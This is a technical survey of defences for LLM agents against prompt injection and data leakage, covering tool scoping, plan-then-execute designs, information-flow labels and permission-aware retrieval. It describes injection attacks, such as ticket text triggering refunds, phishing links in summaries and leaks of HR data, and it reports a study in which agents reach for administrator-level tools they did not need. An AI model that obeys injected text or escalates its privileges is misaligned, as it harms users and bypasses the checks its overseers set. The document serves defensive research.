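### AgenTRIM, PAuth and MiniScope

AgenTRIM limits which tools the agent can use at each step. Before deployment, it makes an inventory of the tools by analysing the agent's code and running the agent. By default it labels tools that change something outside the agent as high-risk and read-only tools as low-risk. While the agent works, the choice of available tools depends on what the agent has just proposed:

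- If it proposes only low-risk tools, all low-risk tools are available.
- If it proposes only high-risk tools, just those tools are available.
- If it proposes a mixture, only the low-risk tools are available and the high-risk call has to wait.

A language model then judges each high-risk call against a short summary of the task's progress.

The filter never stops a proposal that contains only high-risk tools, so only the judge can stop it. The judge doesn't read the agent's reasoning, but the summary it uses draws on tool results, which may contain an attacker's text. Read-only tools also stay available by default, so Ana's agent could still search the HR files unless the company relabelled that search tool or blocked it elsewhere.

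Betser and colleagues report that AgenTRIM had a lower attack success rate than AgentDojo's built-in defences and completed more tasks than the unprotected agent. It took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much. They also present it as a better trade-off than Progent and CaMeL, but the figures for those systems come from other papers, so the comparison mixes different set-ups.

In PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, each service works out which call to expect. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase receives the request and uses its own language model to translate it into the transfer it should expect, which is a payment to Citi of one quarter of the Citi balance. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about a payment of $101.

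Sharma, Jiang and colleagues tested PAuth on a benchmark they built on top of AgentDojo. It contains 100 ordinary tasks and 634 calls in which they had changed a value, substituted a tool or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted all the tasks and blocked all the altered calls. The researchers assume that the request is unambiguous, that the user reviews it carefully, and that each service's model translates it correctly.

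For Ana's email, the mail service could derive the recipient from the ticket record, but not the wording. Requests like Alice's to-do list are harder because the later calls depend on a document that the service has not read when it translates the request. PAuth would probably have to ask the user about each one. Each service also receives the user's request, which discloses more than an ordinary call.

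MiniScope (Zhu et al., 2025) works with OAuth scopes, the permissions that services already define. Some scopes include others. For example, permission to manage tickets includes permission to read them. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope uses this ordering and then chooses among the remaining options with an integer program, which finds the combination of yes-or-no choices with the lowest total weight, based on weights assigned to the permissions.

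A task may have more than one smallest set of permissions. Ana's agent could get the customer's address by reading either the ticket or the customer directory, and neither permission contains the other. The choice then depends on the costs assigned to the permissions, so whoever sets those costs is also writing policy. MiniScope's paper doesn't discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique.

### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

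If a policy permits several tools that can do the same job, the model chooses among them. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested how 11 models make this choice in 544 simulated scenarios in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026). Each scenario has three ordinary tools and three with broader powers, such as an administrator's override, and any of the six can complete the task. The researchers counted a failure if, within five turns, an agent used a more powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

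Six of the models failed in more than 30% of the scenarios. The failure rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. The ordinary tools always returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, on the first call. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

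The simulation encourages escalation because its powerful tools never fail. But real tools also fail, and a refusal by an access check may affect an agent much as a tool failure does, although Yang and colleagues didn't test refusals.

General safety training didn't reliably keep models from using more powerful tools than they needed. One method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's harmful score on a separate safety test from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before switching to a more powerful one reduced this overuse, but less so once tools began to fail.

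Training aimed at this behaviour worked better. It gave models examples of good choices, then used reinforcement learning to reward tasks completed with ordinary tools. The rate at which Qwen3-8B chose an unnecessarily powerful tool fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests hardly changed. In both the training and test scenarios, tools failed on the first call and succeeded on the second, so the improvement may be smaller when tools fail in other ways. Omitting the administrator's override from the policy prevents the model from choosing it at all.

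### The cost of wrong refusals

Tighter rules block more attacks but can also refuse calls that the task needs. If a check wrongly refuses each legitimate call with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal in a task of *n* calls is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Wrong refusals per call | 5 calls | 20 calls | 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 22% |
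| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |

A check that misjudges 2% of legitimate calls interferes with a third of 20-call tasks. Keeping that share to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.26% per call.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A badly written rule refuses the same call every time, so the errors concentrate in fewer tasks, but retrying won't help the agent in those. Some refusals do little harm because the agent finds another permitted way to do the task. Others stop the task or mean the agent has to ask the user.

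### Asking a person to approve

If 2% of calls are wrongly refused, a hundred tasks of 20 calls each will produce about 40 wrong refusals. If each one became an approval request, Ana and her colleagues would spend much of their time confirming things they had already asked for. They might also start clicking without reading, as Surapani and colleagues warn. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues argue that people asked to approve a stream of low-level calls turn on automatic approval. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how users behave.

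Progent asks less often because it requests approval only for expansions, which made up 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo. PAuth aims to ask only when a call departs from the user's request. In its benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five, so approving every call would have interrupted the user much more often.

Claude Code's Auto mode uses a classifier instead of a person to approve actions. It blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the environment the user has declared. Sharma, Lin and colleagues tested it by putting the instruction to make each call in the agent's standing instructions. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, Auto mode allowed every call, presumably because it treated the message as the user's permission. This means users don't have to confirm their own requests, but text pasted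 into a message may also be treated as their permission.

When a person has to decide, the request needs to include enough information to tell a good expansion from a bad one. "Allow the agent to read more tickets?" gives Ana little to judge. A useful request would state that the agent wants to read only ticket 4101, that the customer's message in ticket 4127 prompted the request, and that the contents may appear in the email. It would also show both customers' names, taken from the ticket database, not the model's output. If the names differ, Ana has a clear reason to refuse.

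## Checks that depend on what the agent did before

Suppose Ana also plans the support team's shifts, so HR lets her read one file, a list of absences with the reason for each. She may also email the customer of ticket 4127. If the agent reads the list and emails the customer in one task, it can send a colleague's medical details to the customer, and a check that considers each call separately will allow it. Surapani and colleagues use almost the same example, reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, to argue that a check needs the path that led to a call as well as the call itself.

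One way to prevent this is to fix the agent's steps before it reads any outside text, so that nothing in the ticket can add a read or an email. Another is to label data with how much to trust it and who may read it, and to check the labels whenever the agent sends something out. Many recent systems combine parts of both approaches.

### Planning before reading

In a plan-then-execute agent, a model called the planner turns the request into a structured list of steps, and a separate component called the executor carries them out. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend this pattern mainly because the planner finishes before the agent reads any outside text. An instruction hidden in a web page therefore can't add a step. The plan for Ana's request would be to read ticket 4127, find the refund terms, write a reply and send it. No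 step reads the absence list, so the customer can't get the list by asking for it in the ticket.

The executor should also have only the tool that the current step needs. If a plan calculates a total and then emails the result, the executor should not be able to use the mail tool during the calculation.

A fixed plan doesn't protect the data that passes between its steps. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an agent that finds a company report on the web, summarises it and emails the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can't change those steps but can put a phishing message into the summary.

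Rigid plans also fail when a tool returns an error or the planner guessed wrong, so some designs let the planner revise the plan. By then the agent has read outside text, and any of that text that reaches the planner can shape the new plan. The executor has a similar weakness if it is an agent that runs its own loop on each step, although the attacker can then use only that step's tools.

### CaMeL's programs

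CaMeL, published in 2025, makes the plan a program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes plans written in a restricted form of Python, with a check on each tool call that takes account of where the data came from. For Ana's request, the planning model might write something like this:

```
ticket = read_ticket(4127)
terms = search_articles("refund terms")
body = ask_reader("Answer the question", ticket.message, terms)
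send_mail(ticket.customer_address, body)
```

Here `ask_reader` stands for the second model, which processes text and has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and records the sources of every value. By the last line, it has recorded that `body` depends on the customer's message and the refund terms. If the program had also passed the absence list to `ask_reader`, the list would be among the sources of `body`, and a policy could block `body` from being sent to an outsider.

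A rule based only on where values come from can't distinguish between two values from the same source. Ji and colleagues got CaMeL to open a front door to the wrong person. The daughter's ID and the attacker's ID were in the same message, so such a rule would have treated them alike.

Python also makes strong guarantees difficult, because it is hard to work out in advance where data can go. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out, a variable's type can change while the program runs, errors can change which code runs next, and code can inspect and alter itself.

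CaMeL's larger drawback is that it can't do some tasks, because it writes the whole program before any tool returns a result. In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) cite a result in which CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often take unexpected turns. They also found that CaMeL completed far fewer tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the older GPT-5, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily fix the problem.

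### Tasks that no fixed plan can cover

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a test for whether the steps of a task depend on data the agent has yet to read. Let *D* be the possible states of the data, and *S*(*d*) the set of call sequences, each ending in a response, that solve the task when the data is in state *d*. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

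⋂<sub>*d* ∈ *D*</sub> *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅

Forwarding the top three emails to a colleague is data-independent, because the agent can forward them without reading them. Creating a calendar event only if one of those emails contains a meeting request is data-dependent, because the agent has to read the emails to decide whether to create it.

Costa and colleagues classified the tasks in AgentDojo by hand. They found that 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks were data-dependent.

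A program can handle some of these tasks with a branch, such as "if there is a meeting request, create the event". Alice's to-do list is harder because nobody can write a branch for every possible item. An agent that carries out the list has to let a document influence its next call, so protection has to come from limiting what that call can do with the data.

### Trust levels and permitted readers

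A label in this sense has two parts, a trust level *t* and a set *R* of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the lower trust level and only the readers that both pieces allow:

(*t*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub>) combined with (*t*<sub>2</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub>) = (min(*t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>), *R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>)

Ana's company might assign these labels:

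| Data in the context | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Refund terms | Trusted | Anyone |
| Ticket 4127 | Untrusted | Ana, the customer, the support manager |
| Absence list | Trusted | Ana, the HR manager |
| Request, terms and ticket combined | Untrusted | Ana, the customer, the support manager |
| All four combined | Untrusted | Ana |

The rule for sending is that every recipient must be a permitted reader of the data:

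*recipients* ⊆ *R*

Without the absence list in the context, the customer is in *R* and the system allows the email. Once the list is in the context, *R* contains only Ana, so the system refuses the email. It refuses even if the message doesn't mention anyone's absence, because nobody can reliably determine which parts of the context influenced the model's wording.

This rule limits where data can go, but it doesn't stop the customer's text from causing an action. The ticket could trigger a refund that costs the company money without disclosing any data. Costa and colleagues therefore add a second rule that a call with serious consequences may run only if its label is trusted. If this rule were applied to the whole context, it would also block Ana's ordinary reply, because the agent has to read an untrusted ticket to write it. The systems that use labels differ mostly in how they avoid this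 problem.

### SEAgent's flow graph

SEAgent, the defence by Ji and colleagues, records where information has travelled during a request in a graph with a node for each user, agent, tool call and database involved. When an agent calls a tool, SEAgent adds the call and its arguments to the graph, with an arrow from the agent to the call. When the result comes back, it adds an arrow from the call to the agent.

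The labels describe the parts of the system instead of individual pieces of data. A tool has five:

- whether it acts on something local, external or physical
- whether it reads, writes or executes
- how sensitive the action is
- whether its results come from a trusted source
- whether its results are personal

A policy specifies a path through the graph, conditions on the labels along it, and whether to deny the call, ask the user or allow it. One of the published policies denies any path that starts at a tool returning highly sensitive personal data and ends at the mail tool. If the HR tool has those labels, SEAgent blocks the email to Ana's customer. It would also block an email with the same list to the HR manager unless someone wrote an exception, because the labels don't list who may read the data.

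Another policy denies writes of moderate or high sensitivity after the agent has read from an unverified external source. If the company labels the ticket tool as such a source, SEAgent may block Ana's normal reply. If the company labels the tool as trusted, this policy no longer prevents instructions in a ticket from triggering those writes.

None of the attacks in InjecAgent or AgentDojo succeeded against SEAgent, while 39.1% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on other benchmarks, including API-Bank, which tests whether an agent makes the right tool calls. With conversations merged into single requests, SEAgent's calls were correct more often than the unprotected agent's on tasks with one tool (75% against 70%) and less often on tasks with two (71% against 79%).

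SEAgent wrongly blocked only two of these tasks. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this change would also let through the kind of attack the policy is meant to stop.

In a second test, the researchers kept the conversations in their original form and had SEAgent's memory component select what to carry forward. On two-tool tasks, 50% of calls were then correct, compared with 74% for the unprotected agent. In a third test, with several agents, token use fell sharply, but the researchers had switched off the labels and policies, so the test doesn't measure the overhead of enforcing them.

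The 0% result assumes that the tools come from a trusted supplier, so none of them secretly does something its label leaves out. It also assumes that the labels are correct. In the tests, a language model proposed them and a person checked them. The labels are also assumed to stay fixed while the agent runs, even if a trusted source starts to return hostile text. SEAgent allows any call that matches no policy, which is the opposite of fail-safe defaults. If the company adds a text-message tool, the email policy won't stop the agent from sending the absence list by text.

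### Prompt Flow Integrity's two agents

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) splits the agent in two. The trusted agent has all the user's access but receives only trusted data. The untrusted agent can read anything passed to it but has no tools by default.

For Ana's request, Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) would store the customer's message and give the trusted agent a placeholder, such as #DATA0. The trusted agent sends the placeholder and the required format of the answer to the untrusted agent, which reads the real text and drafts a reply. The trusted agent receives the draft as another placeholder, #DATA1, and calls the mail tool with #DATA1 as the body. PFI then replaces #DATA1 with the draft.

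Before the call runs, PFI uses a fixed check to detect whether untrusted data would be used in an action that the untrusted agent could not take itself. Sending mail is such an action, so PFI shows Ana the text, its source and its intended use, and requests her approval. It also requests approval before the trusted agent follows untrusted text as instructions, for example when a user tells the agent to install a program by following a guide on the web.

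These alerts also cover false information that contains no instruction. A user might ask for a summary of the news and get one with an attacker's phishing link in it. The agent has done what the user asked, so a defence that checks only for unrequested calls would miss the link.

Kim and colleagues extended AgentDojo with attacks of this kind and tested PFI with four models from 2024. No attack succeeded. In their main comparison, PFI completed 62% of the tasks and the unprotected agent 81%. When PFI failed a task that the unprotected agent completed, it was usually because the trusted agent misused placeholders or wrote poor queries. PFI also took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens.

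The researchers counted an attack as stopped whenever PFI alerted the user, so the zero doesn't include attacks that a careless user would approve. They also report no false alarms, but their definition almost guarantees this, because it counts an alert as correct if untrusted data reaches a privileged action, whether or not the data is harmful. By default, PFI treats its final answer as privileged too, so Ana would get one alert for the email and another for the summary of the ticket. She could stop the alerts by marking tickets as always trusted, but she would also lose the protection. On average, PFI raised 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asked before every tool call.

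Results for the same defence can differ sharply between papers. Ji and colleagues found that 0.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against IsolateGPT. Kim and colleagues tested their own version of IsolateGPT and found that attacks succeeded in 72% of tasks. They had added attacks that use false information, and they counted a task as successfully attacked if any type of attack worked. Such differences make success rates from separate studies hard to compare, even when both are 0%.

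### FIDES and hidden variables

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also replaces untrusted text with placeholders, but only when the text would lower the trust level of the context or reduce its readers. Suppose the ticket tool returns the confirmed address as trusted and the customer's message as untrusted. FIDES leaves the address visible to the planning model and stores the message in a variable. The rest of the task might run as follows:

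1. The agent retrieves the refund terms, which are trusted and stay visible.
2. It asks a separate model without tools to answer the customer's question, passing it the terms and the variable. The answer goes into a new variable.
3. It calls the mail tool with the confirmed address as the recipient and the new variable as the body.

The decision to send and the choice of recipient come from trusted data, and only the message body is untrusted. A policy can require the decision and recipient to be trusted but accept an untrusted body, which avoids the problem that would have blocked Ana's reply.

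Separate labels for each argument also solve a problem with the absence list. In FIDES's design, the list can stay in its own variable while the agent plans the shifts. If the agent later answers the customer in the same task, the reply doesn't depend on the list, so the customer is still permitted to read it.

With FIDES's policies switched on, the AgentDojo benchmark's scoring counted three successful attacks, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none had really worked. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded, because nothing prevented the planning model from opening an untrusted variable and reading its contents. Against an ordinary agent without policies, 152 attacks succeeded.

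Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels fitted this benchmark unusually well. Ana's company has no list of future attacks, so it would have to mark more fields as untrusted or accept that it might miss some attacks.

### GAAP and permission for each disclosure

GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), a system by Stanley, Verma and colleagues, protects only the secrecy of the user's data, but it makes fewer assumptions. It doesn't assume that the model, the company that hosts the model or the user's prompt is free of attacks.

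GAAP stores private values under names such as "date of birth", and the model writes a plan that refers to the names. Software on the user's side fills in the values when the plan runs. Before each outside call, it checks whether the user has allowed each private item to go to that recipient. If no decision is on record, GAAP prompts the user for one and saves the answer. It would, for example, prompt Ana to decide whether the contents of the absence file may go to this customer's address. If she refuses, GAAP also blocks that disclosure in later tasks.

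GAAP also keeps a log of everything it has disclosed. Suppose a user's agent gives an airline a passport number at check-in, and the next day the user asks the agent to forward the airline's confirmation to a friend. GAAP uses the log to mark the confirmation as possibly containing the passport number and asks the user about that number specifically. Without the log, the user would have to notice the number in the confirmation.

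GAAP tracks what the branches in the plans can disclose. Suppose the agent emails the customer only if the absence list shows that Ben is on leave. Even an empty email would then reveal that he is away. GAAP therefore applies the list's label to every instruction between the branch and the point where the possible paths meet again. Costa and colleagues deliberately leave this kind of leak open in FIDES, because closing it would block almost any outgoing call after the agent had read something confidential.

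Unlike CaMeL, GAAP lets the model read selected results and write a new plan. The labels on any private data the model reads then apply to every call in that plan.

Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP with GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 tasks and seven attacks that they assembled from earlier work. None of the attacks succeeded. Two other defences each let five of the seven attacks succeed on some tasks. In one, a model judges each call. The other, Conseca, generates a policy for each task.

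On AgentDojo, GAAP completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, and on AgentDyn it did 10% worse. In both tests, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the figures don't show how many tasks a refusal would have stopped. Some failures came from writing instructions too early. In one task, the plan told a text-processing model to find the most recent email about a password reset. The model chose one from a suspicious sender, and the remaining steps used that email without checking it.

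Running both benchmarks cost 2.9 times as much with GAAP as without it, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28. Del Rosario and colleagues expect planning ahead to save money, since the expensive model might run only once. But GAAP's model wrote branches that never ran, and sometimes wrote them again in the next plan.

Users also have to answer questions. In a test with 100 tasks, GAAP asked 1.5 questions per task when it saved users' answers and 3.8 when it didn't. Eighty of the tasks were variations on the other 20, so saving answers would probably eliminate fewer questions for someone whose work is more varied.

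GAAP doesn't protect against harmful actions that disclose nothing new. If Ana has already allowed the refund service to receive the customer's account number, text in the ticket could still trigger a refund. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with a system that controls which actions untrusted text can cause.

### When almost everything becomes restricted

Labels only become stricter as data accumulates. After an hour of mixed work, the context may hold a web page, a ticket and an HR file, and the agent may no longer be allowed to send anything to anyone. Costa and colleagues measured the effect by adding label checks to an ordinary agent that keeps all its data in one context. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o without an attack.

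| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks in three of the four areas. Travel is the exception, because the policies already allowed most of the tools those tasks needed, and GPT-4o made mistakes with the variables. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking tasks it still fails require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

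When the agent needs the content of text hidden in a variable to choose its next step, FIDES can release a small amount of information about it. The agent asks the separate model a question that permits only fixed answers, such as whether any of the emails requests a meeting, and the software rejects any other output. A choice among *k* answers carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit. A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy can let the agent act on the answer.

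The attacker can still control which answer comes back. If the options for Ana's ticket were "explain the terms" and "issue a refund", an attacker could write the ticket so that the model picks the refund. The company should offer only options that it would let a dishonest customer choose. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so the table doesn't show how many more tasks an agent could complete with them.

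More accurate descriptions of tools also reduce over-labelling. GAAP uses short annotations that specify who receives each argument of a call and which arguments can come back in the reply. For instance, a food-ordering service returns the list of dishes but never the password, so its replies don't need the password's label. Annotations for the file and mail tools also let GAAP request permission to share one file with one address, when it might otherwise request permission to share everything in the file system with everyone the mail server can reach. Somebody has to check the annotations, because a wrong one removes a label that should have stayed. In GAAP's own 20 tasks, no failure came from over-labelling.

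A release that is safe once may be unsafe when repeated. If an agent is allowed to release yes-or-no answers about a secret file, 14 answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN in it, since 2<sup>14</sup> is more than the 10,000 possible PINs.

### Limits that count across calls

Refunds add up in the same way. If the company limits each refund to $50, an agent that issues 40 of them can pay out $2,000 without breaking the rule. Labels don't help, because the fortieth refund can have the same label as the first.

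The simplest remedy is to also limit the number of calls. A credential that works for five refunds of up to $50 caps the loss at $250. Surapani and colleagues list such maximum-use limits among the defences for long tasks, and observe that a call that is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. But a per-task limit resets with each new task, so a customer who opens eight tickets, each handled as a separate task, could still get $2,000.

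The company therefore needs a running total that outlasts the task. If *s* is the amount already refunded in the period, *a* the new refund and *L* the limit, the rule is:

*s* + *a* ≤ *L*

With a limit of $500 a day, ten refunds of $50 pass and the eleventh fails. The company also has to choose what the limit covers. A limit per customer stops the person with eight tickets, but not a group of people with one ticket each. A limit for the whole support department stops both, but might block legitimate refunds on a busy day.

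SEAgent's policies can't express this rule because they compare labels and match patterns in arguments but don't add numbers. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES's loop could keep the full sequence of actions and apply rules to all of it, which would let a rule add numbers across actions. Their own policies consider only the latest action.

The refund service can track the total better than any single agent can, because every refund passes through it. It has to check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if the day's refunds stand at $450 and two agents each request $50 at the same moment, the service could read the total for both requests before updating it for either. Both would pass, and the total would reach $550. Each refund also needs its own identifier, so that a retry after a lost connection doesn't pay the customer twice. If agents can also issue store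 credit, the service should count it towards the same limit, or an agent could switch to credit after reaching the refund limit.

Information is harder to add up than money. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant that may read a user's calendar, location, email and contacts, and can combine them to infer a relationship that none of them reveals alone. A company could limit the number of queries, but ten harmless queries may reveal less than two well-chosen ones. Surapani and colleagues mention query limits, data labels and human approval as possible directions, but don't consider any of them a settled answer.

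## Permissions on the knowledge base

A check on the search tool can establish that Ana may search the knowledge base, but not which passages the search will return. Her question about refund terms might match a confidential finance memo on refund losses as closely as it matches the support article. A search engine ranks text by how well it fits the query, and a good fit doesn't mean that the person asking may read it. *Securing the Agent* (2026) calls this the relevance-authorization gap. In the paper's tests on a store shared by several organisations, between 98% and 100% of queries leaked data across organisations when there was no permission check.

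### From a source file to a search result

Suppose the finance memo's access list in the company's file system names six people. The memo then goes through five steps before an agent can use it:

1. A connector, which is a program that copies files out of the source system, reads the memo.
2. The indexing software splits it into passages of a few hundred words.
3. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together.
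4. The software stores the vectors in an index, which is built to find the nearest ones quickly.
5. When an agent searches, the software turns the query into a vector, finds the nearest passages and returns them. The orchestrator adds them to the model's context.

Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The access list can get lost at several points in it. The connector has to index everybody's files, so it usually runs under an account that can read everything, like the shared service account. The fact that it can open the memo therefore doesn't mean Ana is allowed to. The list also belongs to the file, so after the file is split, the passages have no list unless the software copies it to each one. The vector doesn't record permissions either. *Always-On Agents* (2026) observes that an embedding "carries no notion of who may read it". The company therefore has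 to store the permitted readers beside every vector, or at least a reference to the source file.

*Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes such a loss of permission data in its own prototype. A connector for Git, a system that stores versions of files, delivered text without the list of roles allowed to read it, and content leaked from one department's area to another. A permission test exposed the bug before release.

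Copies made after retrieval lose their access lists too. A saved answer to Ben's question about refund losses would contain the memo's figures without its access list. A summary of ten documents should be open only to people who may read all ten, the same intersection rule that applies to data labels. *Always-On Agents* also warns that deleting a document from the index leaves its influence in cached prompts and summaries. The company can limit this by saving the identifiers of the source passages with each answer and rechecking them before anyone else receives it.

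### Filtering after the search

The easiest way to add permissions to an existing index is to search all of it and then discard the passages that Ana may not read. This works badly when she may read only a small part of the collection. Let *p* be the share of passages she may read and *n* the number fetched. If every result has the same independent chance of being permitted, the probability that none of them is permitted is:

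(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 5% and *n* = 10, this is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. Most of her searches would return nothing, even if the knowledge base contains the answer in a document she may read. The system has to fetch *k*/*p* passages to get *k* permitted ones on average, so it would have to fetch 200 to get ten.

| Share Ana may read | Searches with no permitted passage among ten | Passages to fetch for ten permitted ones, on average |
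|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 60% | 200 |
| 20% | 11% | 50 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 20 |

Fetching 200 still leaves her with fewer than ten passages in about 45% of searches, because ten is only the average. Fetching about 310 would give her at least ten passages 95% of the time.

Real searches don't meet the independence assumption, so the average share is a poor guide to what a particular search will return. Ana mostly asks about support matters, and support articles are the documents she may read, so eight of the ten passages nearest to "refund terms" might be permitted. If she asks about pay bands, the nearest passages probably all come from HR files, and fetching 200 may only produce more HR text. Passages from one document also tend to appear together, and they share one access list. If ten results come from two documents with five passages each, the chance that Ana may read neither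 is 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or 90%.

The formula still gives a fair estimate of how many candidates the database must consider. *HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz et al., 2025) tested filtering after the search, using simulated permissions that let the average user read about 3.6% of the documents. For 100 results, the formula gives about 2,800 candidates, and the database had to consider more than 3,000 to maintain its accuracy.

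A fixed limit on the number of candidates is safe only when few forbidden items can appear among them. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), filtering the best 20 matches found exactly as much permitted material as a search that excluded forbidden items from the start. But there were only eight distractors, too few to fill the 20 places. Finance and HR files at Ana's company could easily fill all of them.

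Filtering afterwards can also reveal something about the discarded text. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) studies databases that run a query over all their data and then remove what the user may not see. The processing time, and sometimes the response itself, still depends on the removed data, so an attacker can recover some of it. The researchers call post-filtering "fundamentally flawed" for fine-grained permissions when users can run rich queries, whose results depend on the data in complicated ways. Their case studies cover row-level and document-level security in databases, but vector search may carry a similar risk because its ranking depends on every passage in the index.

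### Filtering before the search

If the system excludes forbidden passages before ranking, Ana gets the ten best passages she is allowed to read. In the same memory experiment, two designs checked permissions before ranking, and neither put a forbidden item into any of 200,000 contexts. A search without permissions put at least one into 82% of its contexts. The two designs also found more of the material that users were entitled to than this search did, presumably because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results.

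Comparing a query with every permitted vector is slow in a large collection, so most vector databases use an approximate index. A common type, HNSW, links each vector to some of its neighbours, and a search follows these links towards closer matches. If the search may only visit permitted vectors, it can get stuck, because the path to a permitted passage may run through forbidden ones. The ACORN index gives each vector more links so that the permitted vectors stay connected. Filtered-DiskANN considers the vectors' labels when adding links.

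Some knowledge bases store linked facts instead of separate passages, and a permitted entry may link to a forbidden one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists a system for such knowledge bases called Retrieval Pivot, which checks permission at every step along the links.

Many teams apply the permission filter in their application's code, where one forgotten condition exposes other people's data. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated such bugs over 1,000 queries and found a leakage rate of 0.2%. The rate was zero when the database itself applied the filter to every query. The 0.2% depends on which bugs the researchers chose to simulate, so it doesn't predict a real company's rate.

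*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a much higher figure from a study by Namboothiri, in which fetching passages first and checking permissions afterwards exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. This is hard to reconcile with the memory study, where a late filter let no forbidden item into the context, and with Mouzouni's experiment, which also found no leaks with a late filter. The 86.1% may include forbidden passages that the search returned to the application before the filter ran. Such passages can still end up in logs or caches, but this is a different kind of exposure from forbidden text reaching the model.

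### Separate indexes for each group

A company can avoid most filtering by building a separate index for each role. Ana's searches would then run only on an index of support documents. This takes more memory, because a document that five roles may read has to be in five indexes.

HoneyBee, by Zhong and colleagues, is a compromise between one shared index and a separate index for each role. It starts with everything in a single partition and repeatedly splits the largest partition until it reaches a memory limit set by the administrator. Each split moves out the roles that give the largest speedup per unit of extra memory, along with all their documents, and duplicates any document that the remaining roles also need. A routing table then directs each user's searches to a small set of partitions that covers everything the user may read.

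The partitions can still contain documents the user isn't allowed to read, so HoneyBee filters the results after each search. If the filter works, a poor split slows searches but doesn't expose restricted documents.

The researchers compared HoneyBee with a PostgreSQL database that searched a shared index and then filtered the results. They generated artificial permissions for 1,000 users and 100 roles, and held accuracy at 95% in the main comparison.

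| Simulated permissions | Memory, with the shared index as 1 | HoneyBee's speed compared with the shared index |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of departments, 10 results | 1.4 | 6 times as fast |
| Hierarchy of departments, 100 results | 1.24 | 13.5 times as fast |
| Two layers of roles, up to 3 per user | About 3 | More than twice as fast |
| Random permissions | 1.9 | 1.3 times as fast |

An index per role took 3.5 times as much memory as a shared index with the hierarchy, and 7 times as much with the two-layer roles. With the two-layer roles, an index for every combination of roles that some user held took 134 times as much memory as a shared index and was only slightly faster than an index per role.

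HoneyBee helps most when documents belong to a few closely related roles and each user has access to only a small share of the documents. In tests where users had up to nine roles, the average user could read more than a quarter of the documents. The shared index was then about as fast as an index per role, so HoneyBee could add little speed. The tests did not use any real company's permissions, which, after years of exceptions and one-off sharing, might resemble the random case more than the tidy hierarchy.

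Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, criticise HoneyBee for keeping all of a role's documents in one partition. Their system, VEDA, first groups vectors into blocks by the exact set of roles that may read them. It then copies blocks to make searches faster, or merges them to save space. A search begins in the indexes that contain only permitted vectors. If it finds ten close matches there, it can cut short the search of the mixed indexes, where it would otherwise have to examine many more candidates.

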